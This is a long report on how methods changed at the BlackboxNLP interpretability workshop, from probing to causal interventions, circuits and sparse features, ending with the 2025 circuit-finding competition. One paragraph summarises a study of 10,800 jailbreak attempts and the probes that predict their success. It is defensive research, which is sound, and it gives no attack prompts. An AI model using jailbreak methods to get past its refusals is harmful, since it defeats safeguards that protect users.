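One paper studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. Without "not", the inference runs the other way, so if they are holding flowers, they are holding plants. The paper's dataset has 2,678 sentence pairs made by replacing a noun with a broader or narrower one, and 1,202 of the pairs contain "not".

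A BERT model trained on a standard inference data set was right on 94.4 per cent of the pairs without "not" and 2.2 per cent of the pairs with it. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model was treating negated sentences almost exactly as if the "not" were missing. This was unsurprising, because the training set had only 38 examples with negation in both sentences. After fine-tuning on some of the negated pairs, BERT scored 90 per cent on other negated pairs whose swapped nouns had not appeared with "not" during fine-tuning.

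A simple procedure solves all these pairs. It works out which noun is broader, stores that relation, and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". To find out whether the fine-tuned BERT does the same, Geiger and colleagues looked for the stored relation at 36 places: the two exchanged nouns and a marker at the start of the input, in each of 12 layers.

In line with the best advice on probing, the researchers used very small probes and checked them with control tasks. The probes predicted the relation with high accuracy and high selectivity at 34 of the 36 places. They also predicted the final answer at 32 places. So the probes did little to narrow down where BERT stores the relation, and they did not show where BERT uses it.

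For the intervention, they ran BERT on one pair, i, and replaced its state at a place L with the state from another pair, j. This is activation patching, which they called an interchange intervention. If L holds the relation between the nouns, and BERT uses it as the procedure does, then for every i and j

BERT with L(i) replaced by L(j) = the procedure with relation(i) replaced by relation(j).

The answer should flip when the two pairs have opposite relations and stay the same otherwise. Suppose the first pair goes from broad to narrow ("trees" to "elms") in a sentence with "not", and the second goes from narrow to broad ("pugs" to "dogs"). The exchange should then change BERT's answer from "follows" to "does not follow".

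After a preliminary search, the researchers focused on the third-layer state of the noun in the second sentence. They ran about seven million exchanges of this state, one for every pair of examples, and looked for groups in which every exchange had the predicted effect. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the exchanges had affected the output at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been less than one hundred-millionth.

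Randomness is easy to rule out, however, and BERT might follow some other procedure that gives the same results on these examples. The largest group contains less than 4 per cent of the data and only 13 of the 69 narrower nouns, but the search method could have missed larger groups, and the researchers tested only one place in full. Their conclusion that BERT "at least partially" follows the procedure fits this evidence if the emphasis is on "partially".

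### What the organizers thought was missing

Alishahi and colleagues ended their 2018 report with a list of needs, the first of which was an agreed way to evaluate methods of analysis. Several authors had only checked whether their results looked plausible and matched what people already believed. Others had asked human judges to rate explanations of a model's decisions, but a judge can only say whether an explanation gives a sensible reason, and the model may have made its decision for a different reason.

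They also wanted more common benchmarks. Two data sets on subject-verb agreement were already popular, one by Linzen and co-authors and the other by Gulordava and co-authors. They hoped for shared tasks too, in which several teams work on the same problem so that others can compare their results.

Researchers made some progress on evaluating explanation methods. In 2019, Arras, Osman and colleagues compared several methods of scoring how much each input word contributes to an LSTM's output. They included a toy arithmetic task as a check, since it is much easier to say what each number should contribute to a sum than what each word should contribute to the classification of a film review. In 2020, Yiding Hao tested such methods on "white-box" LSTMs, whose workings the researcher already knows. These checks are stricter than judging whether an explanation looks plausible, but a method that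 passes on a small artificial network could still fail on BERT.

Shared tasks came more slowly. BlackboxNLP announced a "shared interpretation mission" for 2020, so the organizers were pursuing the idea, but the announcement doesn't show that teams took part or agreed on a standard. A competition on a common benchmark followed in 2025.

The organizers had also hoped to attract more neuroscientists. In the 2019 volume, Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues compared language models with recordings of human brain activity. The workshop had three invited speakers in 2020. Idan Blank discussed what researchers can learn about the brain from language models and vice versa, Roger Levy discussed tests from psycholinguistics, and Anna Rogers discussed whether small parts of BERT can account for its performance. Rogers's question was similar to the one behind later work on circuits, but she came to it through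 research on pruning networks. Nothing in the 2020 talks suggests contact with the mechanistic interpretability community.

### How far a few papers can represent the whole

The four volumes from 2018 to 2021 contain about 136 archival papers. A close reading of a few of them can answer only some questions, such as whether researchers had tried a method at all. Giulianelli and colleagues altered a model's internal states in 2018, and Geiger and colleagues exchanged them in 2020, so researchers at the workshop were already doing more than reading information out of models before 2022.

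These examples can't show how common interventions were, because the first was chosen for winning a prize and the second because exchanging internal states later became a standard method. Choosing papers this way may overstate the early workshop's focus on causes, while choosing only typical studies of BERT would understate it. The 2019 volume also includes a system for detecting political bias in Telugu newspapers and a study of how grammatical errors affect machine translation, neither of which fits a history that runs from probing to intervention.

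The report by the organizers, Alishahi and colleagues, covers more papers, and they knew the whole program. But they chose studies to represent each theme and did not count the papers in each one, so the report cannot serve as a baseline for measuring later change.

Titles are a poor basis for counting papers by method. The only method Giulianelli and colleagues name in their title is "diagnostic classifiers", and Geiger and colleagues name none in theirs. Anyone sorting by title would file the first paper under probing and would probably miss the interventions in the second. A useful count has to draw on abstracts or full texts and allow a paper to belong to more than one category.

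## The turn to causal and circuit papers since 2022

If researchers moved from probing to causal and circuit methods after 2022, the workshop's later proceedings should contain fewer probing papers and more papers that intervene on models or trace circuits. The table below gives this report's own rough count from the abstracts in four volumes: the 2018 proceedings (edited by Linzen and colleagues), *Proceedings of the Fifth BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Bastings, Belinkov, Elazar and colleagues, 2022), *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Kim, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024), and *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It leaves out the 2018 extended abstracts and the four papers about the 2025 competition, because the organizers had set the subject of those four in advance. A paper that combines two methods counts in both rows.

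| Category | What the abstract reports | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Tests of a model's output on chosen or altered inputs | 12/33 | 14/37 | 9/35 | 12/28 |
| Reading internal states | Probes, or other measurements that leave the model as it was | 11/33 | 13/37 | 9/35 | 10/28 |
| Trained probes only (part of the row above) | A classifier trained on internal states | 6/33 | 9/37 | 4/35 | 4/28 |
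| Attribution | Which parts of the input, or which training examples, an output depends on | 9/33 | 5/37 | 7/35 | 3/28 |
| Causal intervention | Changes to internal states and their effect on the output | 1/33 | 4/37 | 9/35 | 7/28 |
| Circuits or sparse features | Parts of a network that work together, or states split into sparse features | 1/33 | 1/37 | 5/35 | 4/28 |
| Other | Studies of training, opinion pieces and the like | 3/33 | 4/37 | 2/35 | 2/28 |
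| Either causal intervention or circuits and sparse features | Each paper counted once | 2/33 | 4/37 | 12/35 | 9/28 |

Causal, circuit and sparse-feature papers together made up 6 per cent of the volume in 2018 and 11 per cent in 2022. Their share then tripled to 34 per cent in 2024 and was 32 per cent in 2025. Including the competition papers would raise the 2025 figure to 41 per cent (13 of 32).

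The evidence for the other half of the claim is weaker. The share of papers with trained probes fell from 24 per cent in 2022 to 11 per cent in 2024, then rose to 14 per cent in 2025. But researchers also read internal states in other ways, such as measuring the distances between them, and papers that read internal states by any method show no steady decline as a group. Behavioural papers had their highest share in 2025. So causal work grew without displacing the rest of the program.

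Researchers also changed how they used probes. None of the nine 2022 abstracts with trained probes also reports an intervention on the model, while three of the four in 2025 do. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that researchers now often used a probe as the first step of an experiment rather than as the whole experiment.

### How far to trust the count

A paper's title can suggest a method the paper does not use or omit one it does. *Probing GPT-3's Linguistic Knowledge on Semantic Tasks*, in the 2022 volume, sounds like a probing paper, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues only prompted the model and examined its answers, so it counts here as behavioural. For 2020, only titles were available for the count. Of the 31 titles in *Proceedings of the Third BlackboxNLP Workshop*, two contain the word "probing" and none mentions an intervention or a circuit. A count by title would miss the interventions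 of Geiger and colleagues, so the table omits 2020.

Another reader would sort some papers differently. Two of the four causal papers from 2022 fit the category only loosely. One explains a small network by pruning neurons, and the other presents a model with a built-in layer of readable entity types that users can alter. The one sparse-feature paper from 2018 is about sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for whole sentences) and predates today's sparse autoencoders. The count excludes papers on changing a model's weights, such as a 2024 study of pruning and a 2025 study of knowledge editing. A stricter or looser rule would change each figure by a few papers, too few to remove the gap between 2022 and 2024.

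The 2023 volume falls in that gap. *BlackboxNLP* lists 14 of the volume's 29 papers by title, and three of those appear from their titles to be causal work: one on components responsible for gender bias, one on "memory injections" that correct a model's reasoning, and one on causal abstraction. The other 11 listed include papers on quantifiers, discourse connectives and a new kind of probe.

All these figures describe accepted papers, but the claim is sometimes made about submissions. The 2023 workshop received 66 submissions and accepted 29 full papers and 17 extended abstracts (BlackboxNLP, 2023). If reviewers had come to prefer causal evidence, the mix of accepted papers could have changed even if the mix of submissions had not. The program also featured 19 interpretability papers from Findings of EMNLP, which do not appear in the workshop's volume. Trends at the workshop also can't be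 assumed to hold for the IA track, which has its own reviewers.

### Finding the neurons responsible

In the causal paper *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022) began with the standard complaint about probing, that existing methods often did not guarantee that a model uses the information they find. They also objected that these methods often did not identify small groups of neurons behind a behaviour. They studied subject-verb agreement and gender bias in LSTMs.

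The practical problem is the number of possible groups. Even 100 neurons can form 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, so nobody can test them all. De Cao and colleagues turned the choice into something that ordinary training methods can solve. Give each neuron a switch zᵢ, which is 1 if the intervention changes that neuron and 0 if it leaves it alone. In simplified form, the search then minimizes

L(z) + λ Σ zᵢ,

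where L is small when changing the chosen neurons shifts the probabilities of the relevant words as intended, and λ is the price of each extra neuron. A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 gives a training method no slope to follow, so they used a smooth approximation during the search. The price on each neuron made the search settle on a small, definite set.

Their method was fast and found better sets of neurons than either REINFORCE, which samples choices at random and favours those that work, or Integrated Gradients, an attribution method. They concluded that each behaviour runs through a small set of neurons that "do not play any other discernible role".

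That conclusion is surprising, because researchers later argued for sparse autoencoders on the grounds that neurons have several roles. Both observations may be right, but for different models or layers. In the same volume, Abdelali, Durrani and colleagues probed transformers trained on Arabic and found that neurons in the embedding layers responded to several properties, while those in the middle layers were specific to one. Whether a neuron has other "discernible" roles also depends on which ones researchers have looked for.

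In the second clear case of 2022, Ban, Jiang and colleagues studied how models handle what linguists call distributivity: if Ann and Bob smiled, then Ann smiled, but if Ann and Bob met, it does not follow that Ann met. The researchers built a test set for this difference and used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given part of the model. How well the models distinguished the two cases was associated with their size and the size of their vocabulary.

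In 2023 Chintam, Beloch and colleagues published *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias in an English Language Model*. As the title indicates, they aimed to alter the responsible components as well as find them. At least this strand of causal work grew out of the workshop's own research. Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema both worked with Giulianelli on the 2018 study of agreement, the first best paper. Hupkes also co-authored the De Cao paper, and Zuidema the Chintam paper.

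### Directions inside a model

Another group of papers examined how models represent information internally. The simplest possibility is that a property corresponds to a direction, so that moving the internal state one way strengthens the property and moving it the other way weakens it. A linear probe can read such a property, and a researcher can change it by adding a vector to the state.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the "world model" inside a model of a board game, meaning its internal record of the state of the game. They argued that finding this record in linear form makes interpretability much easier, and demonstrated this by examining how the model computes the record. The organizers chose the paper for a short talk, according to BlackboxNLP.

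A 2024 paper with Nanda among its authors did the same for sentiment in ordinary text. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) reported a single direction with positive sentiment at one end and negative at the other. They tested it on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

1. With the model intact, accuracy was 100 per cent.
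2. When they removed the sentiment direction at every word and punctuation mark, accuracy fell to 62 per cent.
3. When they removed it at the commas alone, accuracy fell to 82 per cent.

Removing the sentiment direction at commas caused a loss of 18 points, nearly half of the full loss of 38, although commas have no sentiment of their own. Tigges and colleagues inferred that the model stores a summary of the preceding text at places like commas and names, and uses it later. An attribution method that identifies which words carry the sentiment would tend to highlight the adjectives. The remaining 62 per cent leaves room for some sentiment information outside that direction.

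*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) refutes the strong claim that networks represent information only as directions. The researchers trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols. The smallest networks stored each position in the sequence at a different order of magnitude, somewhat as the number 352 holds three digits in its hundreds, tens and units. There is no separate direction for "the second symbol", so methods that search for directions would miss it. The researchers confirmed this interpretation by learning the scale for each position and using it to replace symbols. The counterexample comes from small networks on an artificial task, and larger networks did have linear representations.

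In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024) used interventions to test how far up its layers a language model keeps using earlier words. In prompts such as "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the internal state at "Italy" with the state for "France" from another prompt. The model still answered "Rome" when they made the switch in the top third of the layers, but answered "Paris" when they made it lower down. They also replaced the states of earlier words with random numbers. This often did little harm in the last 30 to 50 per cent of the layers, but in lower layers it could reduce performance to chance. The pattern held across four language models and four tasks, and suggests that a model first gathers information from earlier words and then processes it at the current position.

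Geiger and colleagues had used similar exchanges in 2020 to test whether BERT followed one specific procedure. Ben Artzy and Schwartz instead roughly mapped where information moves within whole models.

### Faster circuits, and heads that undo the work of others

To find a circuit by activation patching, a researcher has to test the connections between the parts of a network, and each test needs a fresh run of the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), replaces these runs with an estimate. With m again as the gap between the two answers' scores, and a′ as the value from another input that replaces a, the estimate is

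m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a.

The derivative on the right is the rate at which the gap changes as a begins to move, and the formula treats that rate as constant. Two forward passes, one for each input, supply a and a′ for every connection in the network, and one backward pass supplies all the derivatives. A network with 10,000 connections thus needs three passes instead of about 10,000 separate tests. The researcher then ranks the connections by estimated effect and prunes the weakest, leaving the proposed circuit.

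The estimate can be badly wrong for large changes. Suppose m = a². Moving a from 1 to 1.1 changes m by 0.21, and the formula gives 0.20. Moving a from 1 to 3 changes m by 8, but the formula gives 4.

Syed and colleagues nevertheless found that their method recovered known circuits better than the alternatives, averaged over all tasks. They measured this by AUC, which is 1 when a method ranks every connection in the circuit above every connection outside it. An approximation can beat methods that use real patching because the comparison is between complete search procedures, and a procedure can rank connections well even with imprecise estimates of their effects. AUC was calculated using earlier researchers' circuits as the right answer, so any mistakes in those circuits would affect the scores.

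Another 2024 paper, *Copy Suppression* by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, studied a single attention head, head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, an early open model from OpenAI. Previous researchers had noticed "negative heads" that consistently favoured the wrong answer on narrow tasks, which seemed a strange thing for training to produce. McDougall and colleagues explained that when earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head lowers that word's score. This improves predictions on ordinary text, because models tend to be too confident that a recent word will come up again, but it hurts performance on tasks whose answer does repeat an earlier word.

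"Copy Suppression" estimated that copy suppression accounts for 76.9 per cent of the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 Small, and supported the mechanism with evidence from the model's weights. This is an unusually complete account of one component, but it leaves nearly a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, and the model has 144 attention heads.

The finding also affects how researchers should interpret interventions. If they switch off (ablate) a head that copies a word too strongly, the suppressing head has nothing left to suppress, so its effect disappears too and the output changes less than expected. This is called self-repair, and copy suppression explained 39 per cent of it on one narrow task. A small effect after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does little in the intact model.

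Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) described a related problem in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. Direct logit attribution calculates how much one component's contribution to the model's running state would raise or lower the score of each possible next word. In a four-layer transformer, they found heads that consistently erased the output of earlier heads. The method still attributes an effect on the model's output to the earlier head, even though a later head has removed it. Workshop papers had tested methods as well as models before the turn to causal work, and this paper continued that practice.

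### Sparse features as shared equipment

To study one feature with a sparse autoencoder, a researcher first has to train an autoencoder for the layer that contains it. Training a complete set for a large model is expensive, and Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) said this had limited research outside industry. They therefore released *Gemma Scope*, a collection of autoencoders trained on every layer and sub-layer of two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and on some layers of the version with 27 billion. These are JumpReLU autoencoders, which set a feature to zero unless its strength passes a learned threshold.

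*Gemma Scope* provides research tools and contains no new explanation of how a model does something. The same is true of other papers in this row of the table. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) cut training time by starting each autoencoder from one already trained on a nearby layer, while maintaining or improving the quality of the features. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) proposed CE-Bench, which tests how interpretable the features are using pairs of contrasting stories, without a second language model as a judge. Its scores had a rank correlation of over 70 per cent with those of an existing benchmark, but this agreement supports CE-Bench only if the existing benchmark measures the right thing.

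*PrivacyScalpel*, by Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025), used features to make language models less likely to repeat personal details memorized from their training data. The researchers took two open models fine-tuned on emails from the company Enron. They used probes to find the layers richest in personal information, split the states there into features with a sparse autoencoder, and suppressed the features tied to that information. The models' leak rate for email addresses fell from 5.15 per cent to zero, and they kept more than 99.4 per cent of their usefulness on other tasks. Suppressing features also gave a better balance of privacy and usefulness than intervening on neurons. The leak rates in the abstract are for email addresses specifically, and a more determined attempt might still extract some.

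*Circuit-Tracer* (2025) combines the study of features and circuits. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues built a free software library that finds the features behind an output, connects them in a graph showing which led to which, and tests the graph by intervening on it. They tried it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Previously, researchers had to combine several tools to do all of this. Michael Hanna also worked on the 2023 gender-bias paper.

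### From reading to steering

Some papers from 2025 combine probes with interventions. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) started from earlier evidence that language models add numbers with a "bag of heuristics", in which separate neurons favour answers with particular numerical patterns. They trained a linear classifier to identify the heuristic from the neurons' activity, with over 90 per cent accuracy. They used the classifier to rank the neurons by importance and picked the top 50. To steer an addition towards a different answer, they set the neurons for the current heuristic to zero and moved those for the desired one towards their usual values. This produced the intended units digit in over 80 per cent of cases and the intended tens digit in nearly 70 per cent.

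Producing a particular wrong answer on demand is better evidence that the researchers understood what these neurons contribute than switching the neurons off and seeing the arithmetic fail. Almost any damage makes a model worse at sums, but a chosen wrong answer is much harder to produce by accident.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) followed a similar plan in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it normally refuses. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes to predict from the model's internal states which attempts would succeed. The probes did well on the kinds of attack they were trained on but poorly on others, so there is probably no single "jailbreak direction". When the researchers used the probes to shift the model's internal states, non-linear probes produced larger and more reliable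 effects than linear ones. As with the recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, looking only for directions would have missed something that affects the output.

Interventions can also achieve less than expected. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a suggestion from earlier work that changing certain "language neurons" makes a model write in a chosen language. In models trained to follow instructions, with prompts that named the desired language, the intervention reduced unwanted language by only 0.83 per cent on average and raised task performance by 0.1 per cent. It made words in the right language more probable, but often not enough to make one of them the top choice, and it disturbed the meaning of the text. These neurons therefore have a causal effect on the output, but changing them is not a usable way to control its language. Papers that show only that an intervention has some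 effect may lead readers to overestimate how much control it gives.

### Why the methods changed

Researchers most directly attribute the turn to dissatisfaction with probing. De Cao and colleagues began with it, and Kirch and colleagues presented their interventions as a way to establish that what the probes found was causally relevant. But this dissatisfaction cannot explain the timing, because the main criticisms date from 2018 and 2019, and in 2022 the workshop still published nine papers that trained probes without intervening. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that researchers at first responded to the criticisms with better probes. The criticisms gave people a reason to intervene, but something else must have made intervention easier or more attractive around 2023.

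One possible reason for the turn is the rise of larger decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and its successors. These models process text from left to right and predict the next word, whereas BERT processes the whole sentence at once, and findings about BERT do not always carry over to them. In a 2024 study of gender agreement, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi used text in which several words each revealed the gender of a later pronoun. BERT relied mostly on the first of these cues, while GPT-2 relied more on the last. Attribution methods are also harder to evaluate on decoder-only models. Researchers often test these methods by deleting the words they mark as important, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) pointed out that text with gaps is unlike anything a next-word predictor was trained on, so the change in its output is hard to interpret.

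The new models therefore gave researchers reasons to redo old work and revise old methods. The models' size explains much less of the turn to causal and circuit papers, since McDougall and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, Janiak and colleagues a four-layer transformer, and De Cao and colleagues LSTMs. Some of the most capable models can't even be studied this way by outsiders, who see only the models' output because the owners keep the weights private. The 2024 volume includes behavioural studies of ChatGPT's answers to personality tests and of how the look of a web page affects Claude 3.

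New tools fit the dates better as an explanation, though they can explain why the work continued more easily than why it began. Attribution patching reduced the computation needed to find circuits, and *Gemma Scope* provided autoencoders that others could use without training their own. Both appeared at the workshop in 2024, after the share of causal papers had already risen. The workshop had also included tools before 2024. The last item in its 2020 volume describes diagnnose, an interpretability library submitted to that year's "shared interpretation mission" (BlackboxNLP, 2020).

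Researchers from outside made a difference in 2024. Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy or Can Rager helped write five of that year's 12 causal, circuit or sparse-feature papers, and none of the three appears in the volumes for 2018, 2020 or 2022. Their influence was greatest on circuits and sparse features, where they helped write four of the five papers. Without their five papers, 7 of the remaining 30 (23 per cent) are still causal or sparse-feature work, twice the share in 2022. The regular papers of 2025 include none by these three, and the share of such papers hardly fell.

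The newcomers thus explain part of the rise. The rest came from others, including some with a long history at the workshop. Afra Alishahi, one of its founders, used a form of activation patching in the study of gender agreement. Authorship doesn't show who learned from whom, though, because people who had never worked with Nanda or Conmy could still have taken up methods from their papers and tutorials.

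BlackboxNLP's 2023 preface listed mechanistic interpretability as a topic a year before the jump in the 2024 volume, so the organizers' invitation may have contributed to the jump. But organizers also add topics because people are already working on them, and the dates fit either explanation.

These causes probably combined to produce the turn. The case for intervening was already familiar by 2019. Open decoder-only models then gave researchers new things to explain, and newcomers brought convenient tools for explaining them.

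### What stayed the same

Some researchers still use probes without intervention, which is enough for some purposes. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a probe on a model's internal states to predict, before the model answered, whether it was likely to make something up. The probe's accuracy averaged 84.32 per cent in a study that covered 15 kinds of task and over 700 datasets. Whether the model itself uses the signal the probe detects matters for explaining such errors, but much less for flagging them, which only requires accurate predictions.

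In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) combined probing with error analysis. Language models write the answer to an addition problem from left to right, so they have to commit to the first digit before working out the carries. The researchers found that models look ahead by only one digit. For example, to write the first digit of 147 + 255 = 402, the model must know whether the tens column carries. The tens digits add up to 9, which carries only if the units do, and the units are two places away. The models failed exactly on problems like this, and they did worse when adding more than two numbers, where carries are more complicated. The pattern of errors provides much of the evidence that an intervention would provide in other studies, because few other explanations predict the same failures.

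Researchers also kept studying linguistic questions after the methods changed. The first best paper, in 2018, studied subject-verb agreement, which was also one of De Cao's two test cases in 2022. Jumelet and Hupkes in 2018, and DeCarlo, Palmer and colleagues in 2023, studied words like "any" and "ever", which mostly need a negative or a question around them. In 2025 Arnold and Gröbner looked at phrases with "with", which can describe a verb ("ate the pasta with a fork") or a noun ("ate the pasta with a sauce"). They wrote prompts that allowed either continuation and found that Gemma 2 was much more likely to continue with a phrase describing the verb. By changing the strength of one attention head, they brought the two readings to 33 and 36 per cent.

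Work on sparse features appeared at the workshop in 2018, well before the recent papers. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues turned dense sentence embeddings into sparse ones, hoping that a person could understand each dimension, and proposed an automatic measure of whether they had succeeded. An extended abstract in the same volume used sparse coding to separate the senses of a word. Neither involved a modern language model, but both aimed to split a dense list of numbers into a few readable parts.

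Researchers still study older models as well. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models choose Chinese classifiers, the small words that come between a number and a noun and depend on the noun. BERT did better than the newer large language models, even after the researchers fine-tuned these for the task. BERT has access to the noun, which comes after the classifier.

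## A shared test: the 2025 competition on locating circuits and causal variables

The workshop's causal and circuit papers used different tasks, models and measures of success, so readers could rarely tell whether one method worked better than another. In 2025 the BlackboxNLP organizers ran a competition to compare methods. The workshop's founders had wished for this kind of competition in 2018.

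The organizers based the competition on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a set of tasks, models and scoring rules that Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and others had released earlier that year. The call for entries, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), invited entrants to look for the circuit behind a behaviour, or for the place where a model stores a particular variable, such as the "1" carried in an addition.

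### Tasks, models and rules

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes five tasks. The fifth, RAVEL, was used only for locating causal variables.

| Task | Example | Right answer | Training examples | Examples in each test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Mary | 10,000 | 1,000 |
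| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 38 | 34,400 additions, 17,400 subtractions | 1,000 of each |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered options | The letter beside "brown" | 110 | 50 |
| ARC | School science questions with four options | A letter | 2,251 easy, 1,119 hard | 1,188 easy, 586 hard |
| RAVEL | "Paris is on the continent of" | Europe | 100,000 | 1,000 |

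The four models were GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The organizers paired a model with a task only if the model got at least 75 per cent of the answers right, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind a skill the model lacks.

The competition was open from 14 May to 1 August. Entrants could practise on a public test set, but final scores came from a private one, and they could submit at most twice a week. For the indirect-object task, the private set used names and objects that did not occur in the public data, so a method that had only adapted to particular names would do badly. To enter the final ranking, a team had to cover the three settings that needed the least compute: GPT-2 and Qwen on indirect objects, and Qwen on multiple choice. According to BlackboxNLP, the organizers and the benchmark's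 creators judged entries on novelty as well as effectiveness.

### How the organizers scored a circuit

In the first problem, entrants gave every connection in the model an importance score, or submitted nine ready-made circuits of different sizes. The organizers kept a circuit's connections intact and patched everything outside it with values from a counterfactual input, a second text that calls for a different answer. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

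f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every connection carries its counterfactual value. Suppose the gap is 3.3 for the circuit, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 4.0 for the full model. Then f = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80 per cent of the difference in m between the empty circuit and the full model.

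Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components, like the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small, push against the right answer, and a circuit without them can outperform the full model. If the gap in the example were 7.5, f would be 2. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) had used a score of the same form in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* and pointed out the problem. Picking the connections with the highest positive scores gives a circuit that performs better, but it omits components that matter because they lower the model's performance.

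The organizers therefore reported two measures. They calculated f for circuits with at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the connections and plotted it against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. A constant f of 0.8 would give a CPR of 0.8 and a CMD of 0.2, while a constant f of 1.5 would give a better CPR (1.5) but a worse CMD (0.5).

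Small circuits seem to add very little to either total. On a linear scale of size, the step from 20 to 50 per cent is 300 times as wide as the step from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The organizers seem to have used such a scale, because a random ranking of connections had a CMD of about 0.75, as one would expect if the curve stayed at zero until the circuit contained half the network and then rose in a straight line to 1. Yet a person is much more likely to understand a circuit with 0.1 per cent of a model's connections than one with half of them.

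### The circuit entries and their margins

Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Most of them started from attribution patching, the quick estimate that Syed, Rager and Conmy presented at the workshop in 2024. EAP-IG-inputs, the benchmark's best version of attribution patching, corrects the estimate's main weakness by averaging the slope at several points between the two inputs. In the earlier example, where m = a² and a moves from 1 to 3, the slopes at 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 6. Their average is 4, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the true change of 8.

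Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods in three ways in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Their parallel ensemble averaged the scores from three versions of attribution patching. Their sequential ensemble used EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns how much of each connection to keep. Their hybrid ensemble averaged all four sets of scores.

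In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) scored entire paths from the model's input to its output. Their method aims to remove the effect of one path alone, whereas patching a single connection changes every path that runs through it.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the scores from attribution patching and changed how a circuit is put together from them. The usual "greedy" procedure starts at the output and works backwards, always adding the best connection available at that point. It can miss a weak connection that is the only route to several strong ones. They replaced it with an optimization over all connections at once:

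maximize Σ a(e)·x(e), with Σ x(e) ≤ k,

where a(e) is the score of connection e, x(e) is 1 if the circuit includes it and 0 if not, and k is the largest number allowed. Further conditions keep the circuit connected from input to output.

They also tried two filters. One guaranteed a minimum share of connections with positive scores. The other recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the training data and dropped connections whose sign was unreliable. The second filter was needed because, for GPT-2 on indirect objects, 9.1 per cent of the connections with non-negligible scores helped in some samples and hurt in others.

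The table gives CPR on the private test for the three required settings. The last two averages are simple means of the figures beside them.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen, indirect objects | Qwen, multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Parallel ensemble (Mondorf and colleagues) | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Sequential ensemble (Mondorf and colleagues) | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
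| Hybrid ensemble (Mondorf and colleagues) | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| Better selection (Nikankin and colleagues) | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 1.55 |
| Path scoring (Brunello and colleagues) | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.01 |

The hybrid ensemble had the best CPR in all three settings, tying with the parallel ensemble in one. Its average CPR was 15 per cent above the baseline, but about three-quarters of the gain came from GPT-2. On CMD, the hybrid and the baseline both averaged 0.03.

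Arad and colleagues judged the CMD scores of Nikankin and colleagues especially strong, at 0.02, 0.01 and 0.08. Whether these scores beat the baseline, EAP-IG-inputs, depends on which baseline figures one uses. The organizers' table of private-test results gives 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08 for the baseline, but Mondorf and colleagues report those numbers as public-test scores copied from the benchmark's original paper. Their private-test figures for the baseline are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05, which would leave Nikankin and colleagues level with it in two settings and behind in the third.

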